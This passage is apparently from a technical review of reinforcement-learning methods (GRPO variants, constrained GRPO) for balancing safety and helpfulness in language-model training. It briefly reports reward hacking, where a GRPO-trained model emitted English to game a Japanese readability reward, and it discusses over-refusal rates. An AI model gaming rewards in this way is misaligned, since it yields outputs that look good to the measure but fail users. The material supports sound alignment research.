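Adding the scores first gives the dangerous answer the highest advantage. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.24 in this group and safety only 0.43, so helpfulness dominates the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks both contributions by the same factor. Normalizing each score before adding them puts the two goals on the same scale, and training then makes the dangerous answer less likely.

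A developer could get the same result here by multiplying the safety score by about five before adding the scores. But the right multiplier depends on the scores' spreads, which differ between prompts and change during training.

### MO-GRPO and equal influence

In September 2025, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proposed in *MO-GRPO* that each reward be normalized before the rewards are added. They measured a reward's influence by its correlation with the final advantage. If rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, adding first gives each reward an influence of $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have influences of 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing first gives each of $K$ rewards an influence of $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two rewards.

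For rewards that may be correlated, they proved that the influence is

$$\frac{1+Z_k}{\sqrt{K+Y}}$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum of reward $k$'s correlations with the other rewards and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_k$. Two rewards always have equal influence, since they share a single correlation. Three or more may not. Suppose that HydroX AI's scores for politeness, meaningfulness and actionability had correlations of 0.8 with each other and none with safety. Each of those three would have an influence of 0.88, and safety would have 0.34. Normalizing removes differences in scale, but it doesn't stop several similar rewards from outvoting a different one.

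The clearest experiment involved translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in English, which the readability formula scored highly because they contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

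In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the two methods' win rates against the original model were then nearly equal, at 71.5% and 74.0%. So MO-GRPO helped most when a reward had an obvious loophole, and closing it directly worked about as well. Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalizing rewards with fixed averages and standard deviations, estimated in advance. This also prevented the reward hacking, which suggests that putting rewards on a sensible scale matters more than recalculating that scale for every group.

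Giving conflicting rewards equal influence sometimes led to almost no learning. In one test, a reward model that tended to prefer long answers competed with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO left a Qwen model's two scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, compared with 5.55 and 0.42 before training. The team considers this the right outcome when the two goals are equally important. It would be a poor outcome for a model that starts out unsafe, and the team acknowledges that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

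Dividing by the spread also magnifies tiny differences in safety scores that may be pure noise, as it does with a single reward. Adding the rewards before normalizing would let a real difference in helpfulness outweigh this noise, but normalizing each reward first gives the noise as much influence as helpfulness.

### GDPO and the distinctions that GRPO loses

In January 2026, NVIDIA followed with group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which uses the same sum of separate advantages and adds one more step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) were mainly concerned that adding the rewards together before normalizing them erases distinctions between responses.

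Suppose two groups each contain two responses, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071, although the better response in the second group earned both rewards. GDPO also gives the first group ±0.7071, but gives the second ±1.4142. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. With the population standard deviation, used in the earlier examples, GDPO would give ±1 and ±2.

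GDPO's extra step, batch normalization, subtracts the average of all the summed advantages in the training batch and divides by their standard deviation. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. Dividing the whole batch by one number preserves the 2-to-1 ratio between the groups. If the batch contained only these two groups, ±1 and ±2 would become ±0.63 and ±1.26. Batch normalization keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards, and without it some training runs failed to converge.

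In *BalCapRL*, an Apple study of image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version of NVIDIA's point. If the other responses in a group stay the same, adding the rewards before normalizing them gives a response the same advantage for every combination of scores with the same total. This is a drawback only if the developer cares about something besides the total, because equal totals should count equally when the total is the goal. GDPO in effect optimizes a different objective, in which each reward has a weight of $1/\sigma_k$ that changes from prompt to prompt.

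### Better tool use, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its average rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so weighting the rewards better might have given GRPO some of the same benefit. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, left the smaller model with a format score of 0%.

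In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the AIME, a difficult American competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long before | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
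| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter with some loss of accuracy, though GDPO lost less. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10.

The coding experiment added a third reward, for code that ran without errors. GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

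None of these experiments tests safety, which can conflict with usefulness more than length or format does. A model can nearly always shorten a correct answer or put it in the right format, but it can't make bomb instructions safe without making them less useful for building a bomb.

### When safety and helpfulness cancel out

One of NVIDIA's own examples shows what happens when two goals are exactly opposed. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. *GDPO* claims that its method would give non-zero advantages here. The separate advantages are indeed non-zero:

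$$(+0.71,\,+0.71,\,-1.41)\quad\text{and}\quad(-0.71,\,-0.71,\,+1.41)$$

But with equal weights they add up to zero for every response, and batch normalization leaves those sums at zero, so this group gives GDPO no training signal either.

Suppose the first reward is safety, the second is helpfulness, and the group contains two flat refusals and one dangerous answer. Training then doesn't discourage the dangerous answer at all. The same thing happens whenever helpfulness falls linearly as safety rises, whatever the size of the scores. Giving safety a higher weight makes training favor the refusals, but helpfulness then only weakens that effect and can't reverse it.

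A fourth response that is both safe and helpful would change this. With population standard deviations, that response gets an advantage of +1.58, each refusal gets −0.42 and the dangerous answer gets −0.73. The dangerous answer ranks last only because its failure is the rarer one. In a group with two dangerous answers, one refusal and one careful answer, each dangerous answer gets −0.42 and the refusal gets −0.73. GDPO does distinguish between responses with the same total reward, but not by how serious their failures are.

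*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which used GDPO as a baseline for training caregiver agents, points out that a response can violate a safety rule and still get a positive total advantage if its other scores are high enough. In the first table above, the dangerous answer had separate advantages of +1.34 for helpfulness and −1.73 for safety. If two more rewards had followed the same pattern as helpfulness, its total advantage would have been +2.29.

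*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, tries to fix the cancellation by dropping any response whose separate advantages have opposite signs. A softer version drops a response if the absolute value of its summed advantage is too small relative to the sum of the absolute values of its separate advantages. Both versions also make smaller updates on prompts where they dropped many responses. The reward models used for training also scored the results on helpfulness and safety. On a Llama model, GDPO and GRPO both averaged about 5.76. On a Qwen model, GDPO averaged 5.60 and GRPO 5.43. The strict version raised the averages to 5.81 on Llama and 5.70 on Qwen.

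The filter works oddly for safety. Of the four responses in the first table, it would keep only the careful, useful answer. The dangerous answer is helpful but unsafe, so its advantages conflict and it gets no penalty. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the discarded information by comparing responses in pairs. When one response is at least as good as the other on every reward and better on at least one, it adds a DPO-like loss that favours the better response. In a tool-calling task with two rewards, 88% of the filtered responses could be ranked this way against another response in their group. In the first table, this would restore a penalty for the vague answer and the refusal but not for the dangerous answer, because no safe answer is as helpful.

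### Paying for one goal only after another

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that giving one goal a larger weight can fail to prioritize it when the other goal is easier. In the mathematics experiment, the models earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

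One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness advantages are all zero, and a large weight leaves them at zero. The length reward then determines the whole update, however small its weight. Other teams have used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weights during GRPO training, but this has the same limitation within a group.

The alternative is a conditional reward. If a response's score on one goal reaches a set threshold, it receives its usual reward for a second goal. Otherwise, it receives no reward for the second goal.

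When the team rewarded short answers only if they were correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training. Its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO's accuracy also improved, but only to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Changing the weight on length had a steadier effect than before.

For safety, the natural version gives a reward for helpfulness only if the response is safe enough. This solves the problem with OpenAI's multiplication of the two scores, which ranked an unsafe answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety above a flat refusal with 0.1 and 1.0. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the developer adds the two rewards, the unsafe answer gets 0.2, the refusal gets 1.1, and a safe partial answer with 0.6 and 1.0 gets 1.6. The condition also prevents the cancellation in NVIDIA's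 example, because the dangerous answer gets no helpfulness reward and only the safety advantages remain.

But those advantages push the policy toward refusal, and the policy gets no reward for helpfulness until it writes an answer that is both safe and useful. NVIDIA's experiment made the easy reward depend on the hard one. Putting safety first often makes the hard reward depend on the easy one, because a model can be safe simply by refusing. This approach also depends on the classifier used for the threshold. Llama 2's similar threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses.

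*AUDITPLAN* (2026) aims to make it harder for a model to earn a safety reward just by refusing. The model writes a plan before it answers, and a safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. A model that refuses without recognizing the actual threat therefore loses reward. However, an unsafe answer with a wrong but properly formatted plan gets a base reward of 0, which is higher than the −0.5 for a safe answer with a wrong plan. A separate safety term in the full reward has to make up the difference.

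*What Broke & Why* also recommends conditional rewards, after four failed attempts to train with variants of GDPO. One attempt used five rewards, and according to the guide, the extra rewards diluted the signal for correctness. Two of the four runs also crashed, became unstable or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

### Training separate policies and combining them

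In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues object that GDPO still combines the advantages before each update, so conflicting goals pull the policy in different directions. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. It combines the policies only when generating text.

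A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. PRISM adds up the logits from its policies:

$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

Here $z_k^+$ comes from the positive policy for goal $k$ and $z^-$ from the negative policy. Subtracting $z^-$ lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under the negative policy.

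Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness policy gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, the safety policy 20% and the negative policy 70%. With weights of 0.525 on each positive policy and 0.05 on the negative one, the combined probability is 59%. Changing the positive weights to 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.80 for safety lowers it to 35%. A developer can adjust the weights without retraining, but anyone with a copy of the model can also adjust them to make it less safe.

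The policies share one network, but each has its own prefix, a short set of trainable vectors that the network receives with the prompt. During training, the combined policy generates a group of responses, and each positive policy learns from the advantages for its own reward. The negative policy learns from a combination of all the advantages in which one very low advantage counts heavily. Its updates change only its prefix, so the shared network does not learn bad behaviour from them. The positive policies' updates do change the shared network, so helpfulness and safety can still push the same parameters in opposite directions.

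The theory behind PRISM also starts from a weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty and an extra penalty for failing on any goal. As in DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this policy splits into one factor for each goal. PRISM therefore still optimizes a weighted sum, but by a different method. The split is exact for whole responses, but combining logits token by token is approximate, because the model rescales the probabilities at each token.

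Liang and colleagues report that PRISM made large gains on science questions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of this gain came from following the required format. On the harder of the two benchmarks, PRISM's format score was 81.3% against GDPO's 26.3%, while its accuracy was 33.0% against 28.4%. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points on a Qwen model of the same size, but it averages PRISM's scores on one benchmark differently from the other methods' scores. Using the same average for all of them reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. On a larger Qwen model, PRISM led by only 0.6 points.

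The helpfulness and safety experiment used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and two public reward models. The table shows average scores on three sets of prompts, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Method | Alpaca | Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Safe RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards added | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
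| GDPO | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

PRISM has the highest score in every column, but its lead in harmlessness on the Safe RLHF prompts, the set most directly about safety, is only 0.02. Adding the rewards, multiplying them and normalizing them separately gave almost identical results. The original model's scores are missing, so the training may have been too light for differences between these methods to show. Harmful-response and over-refusal rates are also missing, so PRISM's higher averages could come from fewer dangerous answers or from slightly better versions of answers that were already safe.

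## 2026: setting explicit limits on harm and refusal inside GRPO

A developer may want a model to help with at most 5% of harmful requests and refuse at most 5% of harmless ones. No formula converts those limits into reward weights, so developers usually guess the weights, train a model, measure both rates and try again. In February, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set limits on such rates directly in GRPO, using a Lagrange multiplier for each limit as Safe RLHF does. They tested the method on driving and arithmetic. In November, Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied such limits to harmful requests and found two reasons why the limits can have little or no effect.

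### A rate instead of a weight

Finding penalty weights that work gets harder with each added requirement. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a simulated character to reach a destination while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

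They instead gave each response a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of responses that break the rule. A limit of 0.05 then means that at most 5% of responses may break the rule, whereas the limit of −3 in Safe RLHF has no obvious meaning outside its own cost model.

Costs of 0 and 1 also stop very safe responses from offsetting dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one of their experiments, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and training with that limit made it no safer. With costs of 0 and 1, the average would have been close to 0.5. But minor and severe harms would then count equally, as they do with SafeDPO's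 yes-or-no labels.

### How Constrained GRPO works

Constrained GRPO combines these costs with separate normalization, the method that MO-GRPO and GDPO use for several rewards. Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $C_{k,i}$ its cost under rule $k$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ again the group's average and standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \lambda_R=1-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

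After each batch, training compares the share of responses that broke rule $k$ with the limit and adjusts $\lambda_k$ accordingly, much as Safe RLHF does. Because the weights add up to one, a rule that the policy keeps breaking can account for most of the update without making the update grow indefinitely.

The simpler option is to compute the total $S=\lambda_R R-\sum_k\lambda_k C_k$ first and normalize that. Girgis and colleagues proved that a multiplier then has side effects. For one group, let $N_R$ and $N_k$ be the directions in parameter space that raise the reward and cost $k$. The update is $g=D/\sigma_S$, where $D=\lambda_R N_R-\sum_k\lambda_k N_k$. Leaving aside the rule that the weights add up to one, a small increase in $\lambda_k$ changes the update at the rate

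$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_k}=-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_k)}{\sigma_S^3}\,D$$

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost $k$. The second term comes from the shared denominator. Responses with a high cost usually have a low total, so the covariance is usually negative and the second term shrinks the whole update, including the parts that raise the reward and enforce the other limits.

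They also worked out each component's effective weight, the weight that would give the same advantages if each component were normalized first. It equals $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. Suppose four responses have helpfulness scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last two are harmful. The standard deviation is then 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harm | Effective weight on helpfulness | Effective weight on harm |
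|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

In the first row, harm already has more influence than helpfulness despite its small multiplier. Doubling that multiplier raises harm's effective weight by only a quarter and nearly halves the effective weight of helpfulness.

This distortion is real but narrower than Girgis and colleagues suggest. The shared denominator divides both effective weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The second term in the formula also points along $D$, so within one group it changes the size of the update but not its direction. The distortion affects how groups are weighted against each other, because each prompt has its own denominator, and how the update is balanced against the KL penalty. Normalizing separately avoids this but, as in MO-GRPO, changes the trade-off between objectives. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge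 that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem, so the case for it depends on experiments.

### Lava, driving and arithmetic

The smallest experiment used a grid of 100 squares, 20% of them lava. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running its battery low at most 1% of the time. When the signals were normalized separately, both rates rose toward the limit as the agent used the risk it was allowed. Adding the signals before normalizing them drove both rates almost to zero early in training, even with small multipliers, and the agent reached its goal less reliably, a failure whose equivalent in a chatbot would be over-refusal.

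For driving, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with limits of 1% each on causing collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Constrained GRPO raised the overall score on real scenes from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.774. Adding before normalizing gave 0.743, and normalizing separately with equal fixed weights gave 0.490. PPO with multipliers scored 0.737 on these scenes but slightly outperformed Constrained GRPO on harder synthetic ones, 0.536 to 0.516. During training, the Constrained GRPO policy met the limit on leaving the drivable area, but its compliance score on the real test scenes was only 92.8%.

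The arithmetic experiment shows the same gap between training and testing. The reward favored short answers to school mathematics problems, and the limits covered wrong answers and incorrect formatting.

| Model size | Limit on wrong answers | Constrained GRPO | Adding first | GDPO | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 28.8% | 36.0% | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 19.8% | 24.9% | 23.0% | 35.8% |
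| 7 billion | 5% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 23.2% | 10.9% |

All the constrained models met their limits on the training problems. On the test problems, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with Constrained GRPO made twice as many errors as its limit allowed, and the largest model made more than twice as many. Constrained GRPO still beat GDPO at every size. However, GDPO's largest model wrote answers half as long, so different weights might have narrowed the gap.

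None of these experiments involves harmful text. *SafeDojo* applied the method to robots, but a medical test is closer to the choice between answering and declining. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a family doctor who must either treat a simulated patient or refer the patient to a specialist. Before training, the model failed to refer 89.6% of the patients who needed a specialist. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 83.6% and Constrained GRPO to 82.1%, a difference of three patients out of 201. Constrained GRPO also made slightly fewer unnecessary referrals, but the result is still far from safe enough for a clinic.

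### Two limits for harmful and harmless requests

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The dangerous part of a request may appear only in the image, for example when a picture names an illegal activity and the text asks for steps to perform it. Han allowed harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refusals on at most 10% of harmless ones.

A separate scorer model receives the request's text and the response, but not the image. For a harmful prompt, it estimates the probability $p$ that the response gives real help with the request, and the reward is $1-p$. For a harmless prompt, it estimates the probability that the response is useful and the probability that it is a refusal, and the reward combines the two. The dataset determines which prompts count as harmful.

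Each limit has a multiplier, which training updates after every step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+0.5\,(\hat{c}-0.10)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is a moving average of the scorer's probabilities, and $\lambda$ must stay between 0 and 10. These costs are probabilities instead of 0s and 1s, so their average equals the true rate only if the probabilities are accurate.

*CARGO-VL* (2026) also set limits on two opposite errors in vision-language models: answering without support and declining to answer too often. Freezing the multipliers brought back one-sided errors.

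### How normalization cancels the multiplier

On a harmful prompt, the penalty turns the reward of response $i$ into

$$r_i=1-p_i-\lambda p_i=1-(1+\lambda)\,p_i$$

A larger multiplier stretches the differences between responses by a factor of $1+\lambda$. It stretches their standard deviation by the same factor, so standard GRPO divides the effect away:

$$A_i=\frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar{p})}{(1+\lambda)\,\sigma_p}=-\frac{p_i-\bar{p}}{\sigma_p}$$

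For two responses with harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, a multiplier of 0 gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A multiplier of 4 gives rewards of 0 and −2, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, and the policy gets the same update however badly it breaks the limit.

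Either of two changes lets the multiplier take effect. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, gives advantages of ±0.2 with a multiplier of 0 and ±1 with a multiplier of 4. Normalizing the reward and the penalty separately, as in Constrained GRPO, gives ±1 and ±5 for the same multipliers.

The cancellation is complete only because Han's reward on harmful prompts measures only harm. If it also measured helpfulness, a larger multiplier would still change which responses scored highest, and the result would be the partial distortion that Girgis and colleagues describe. But many safety datasets separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones in the same way, so the problem could easily arise elsewhere.

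### A scorer that ranks well but gets the rate wrong

Han's main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose language model used without extra training, with its answer probabilities serving as scores. It ranked responses fairly well, scoring the harmful response above the harmless one in 84% to 90% of pairs. GRPO mostly relies on this ranking, but a limit also requires the average score to match the true rate, which good ranking doesn't guarantee.

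On harmless prompts, the scorer put the average chance of refusal at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, a bias of +0.16. The multiplier stops rising only when the scorer's average comes down to the limit. For that to happen, the true refusal rate would have to be

$$0.10-0.16=-0.06$$

Meeting the refusal limit would have required a refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and reached 2.8 by the end of one run. This steadily pushed the policy not to refuse, which worked against the limit on harm.

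If the scorer's bias is $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, a multiplier that settles between its bounds holds the true rate at $\varepsilon-b$. If the policy cannot reach a rate that low, the multiplier climbs to its cap. If the policy's current rate is already below $\varepsilon-b$, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

Han tested this with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities. Raising every probability to the power of 0.3 inflates the scores, turning 0.1 into 0.5, and raising it to the power of 3 deflates them, turning 0.1 into 0.001. Neither changes the order of the responses. With the unmodified scores, harm was 7.5%. The deflated scores switched both limits off, and harm was 12.2%. The inflated scores sent both multipliers to the cap of 10 in all three runs. Harm was then 7.1%, but the arbitrary cap determined that outcome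 instead of the limit.

TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities, so events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time. In Han's experiment, Jev's bias was −0.03 for harm and +0.06 for refusal, smaller than the open model's. That accuracy may not carry over to other tasks. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev and several other models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search, and none produced calibrated probabilities without correction.

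### What the repair achieved

Correcting the scorer takes about 200 labelled responses per question. Han used them to fit a map from raw scores to corrected probabilities that never reverses the order of two responses. The penalty and the comparison with the limit use the corrected values. The basic reward keeps the raw scores, because the map gives many slightly different responses the same value, and GRPO needs those differences. On held-out labels, the map reduced the bias to about 0.01.

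The table shows the harmful-response rate on 1,037 held-out prompts, averaged over three runs. A judge model, which Han didn't use as a reward, labelled the responses.

| Calculation of advantages | No limit | Limit with raw scores | Limit with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | not tested | 10.2% |
| Reward and penalty normalized separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

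Both repairs were necessary. Correcting the scores under standard GRPO had no effect, even though the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. Fixing the advantages but keeping the raw scores helped only a little. Making both repairs cut the harm rate from 8.9% to 4.8%, with a reduction in every run. On HADES, a benchmark of image attacks not used in training or calibration, the rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

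With the same scorer and no division by the standard deviation, a constant harm multiplier of 2 left harm at 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected limits. With Jev, a constant multiplier of 2 did about as well as the limit, at 8.1% against 7.6%. A constant multiplier of 1.42, its final value in the run with the limit, left harm at 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty. So how the multiplier changes during training may matter in short runs, as it seemed to in Safe RLHF. But these are single runs, and the benefit of the Jev limit ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 points across three runs.

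A badly calibrated limit can also make an already safe model less safe. On a larger, 8-billion-parameter policy, the corrected limits stayed inactive because the policy already met them. Limits based on raw scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

### Over-refusal: 4% or 2%?

*Safety as a Budget* gives two figures for over-refusal after the repair. The results tables list 4% on 100 harmless prompts, while the abstract gives at most 2% on 400. The larger set appears to combine those 100 prompts, which come from MOSSBench and resemble dangerous requests, with 300 safe prompts from another benchmark, MSSBench. The model refused four of the MOSSBench prompts and less than 1% of the MSSBench prompts, which is at most two, so the combined rate would be at most six in 400, or 1.5%.

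The 4% figure is the better measure of needless refusal because it comes from prompts that a cautious model is likely to get wrong. Standard GRPO averaged 1.3% on them, so the repaired method refused about three more prompts in every 100. The 4% rate was still far below the 10% limit, so the refusal multiplier stayed near zero and did nothing to prevent the increase.

Han also tested the original model with no training, only an instruction to decline harmful requests. Harm fell to 5.0% on the held-out prompts and 12.4% on HADES, almost matching the trained model. But the instructed model refused 25% of the 100 harmless prompts. The trained model's main advantage is therefore that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

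### How much a measured rate can promise

The evidence comes from one author's experiments with a small model. Training lasted 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt, for a total of 2,560 responses. Han selected 120 harmful prompts on which the model sometimes, but not always, gave harmful help, so the method had useful comparisons from the start.

The runs may also have been too short to show the long-run effect of the limits. In one run with corrected scores, the labelled harm rate on training prompts was 3.2% over the last 20 steps, well below the 10% limit. Under the update rule, the multiplier should have been falling by roughly 0.02 to 0.05 per step. Han describes the multiplier as settled, but a longer run might have let the penalty shrink and harm rise toward 10%. With Jev and a 5% limit, the scorer's estimate had fallen only to 9% when training ended,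 and the multiplier was still rising.

A limit applies to the training prompts, and harm rates on other prompts can be very different. Under the same 10% limit, the best method produced harmful responses to 4.8% of the main test prompts and 12.8% of the HADES prompts. The rate per response also understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed. When Han sampled three responses to each prompt, 10.3% of attacks still succeeded at least once with corrected scores, down from 19.2%.

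The choice of judge can determine whether a model meets its limit. For one model trained with corrected scores, a text-only judge classified 7.1% of responses as harmful, while a judge that could also see the images classified 12.6% as harmful. A human annotator agreed more closely with the text-only judge. Both judges ranked the training methods similarly, so the improvement is better established than the absolute rate. The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter as much as the training method. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 sets of instructions with a single judge model, and DeepSeek-V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

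Very strict limits are harder still, because Han's method uses the judge's labels without correcting for its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a measured rate when those errors are known. The human audit implies that the text-only judge wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless responses. With that judge, even a perfectly safe policy would appear to break a 1% limit, and a developer might want a far lower limit for help with weapons.

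Calibration also can't identify harmful responses that the scorer mistakes for safe ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful responses in a public test set as safe with high confidence. A map fitted to labelled responses can correct the average for such misses, but it gives a missed response the same low penalty as a safe one with the same score. If training makes those misses more common, the measured rate can stay within the limit while the true rate rises. A second classifier would help only partly, since Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, two widely used ones, each missed about half of the same 30 responses.

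## 2026: when every sampled answer is unsafe

Han chose harmful prompts that drew a mix of safe and unsafe responses. On harder prompts, every response in a group may be unsafe, and the model then learns nothing from that group under GRPO. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined this problem and proposed Beacon, which supplies a safe answer from outside the group.

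### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose a judge scores each response 0 or 1 for safety, and let $p$ be the chance that one response to a particular prompt is safe. A group of $G$ independent responses is entirely safe with probability $p^G$ and entirely unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that it contains both kinds is therefore

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance of getting both safe and unsafe ones is 99% when the model is safe half the time, 34% when it is safe 5% of the time, and 8% when it is safe 1% of the time. At 1%, a developer would need groups of 69 for an even chance of seeing at least one safe response.

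When all the answers in a group get the same score, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, a failure that researchers call advantage collapse. This does little harm when every answer is safe. But the advantages are also zero when all eight answers in a group are dangerous and score the same, even though those are the prompts where the model most needs to change.

A model's average safety doesn't show how often every answer in a group is unsafe. A model that is safe half the time on every prompt produces safe and unsafe answers in nearly all its groups, while one that is always safe on half the prompts and never safe on the rest has the same average but no mixed groups. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, Chen and colleagues found that about half the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe.

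The same thing happens outside safety. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that 28% to 45% of groups had rewards with practically no spread. Across 245 training runs, this collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, though, which affect both the collapse rate and final accuracy.

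The remedy adds invented rewards when it calculates a group's average reward and standard deviation. If eight responses all score 0 and the method adds one invented reward of 0.1, each real response gets an advantage of −0.35. This raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 points. In safety training, it would make all eight unsafe answers less likely without giving the model a safe one to learn from, so the probability could move to other unsafe answers.

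Graded safety scores avoid exact ties, but because GRPO magnifies tiny differences, training can then make one of eight equally dangerous answers more likely.

### How an entropy bonus can spread unsafe answers

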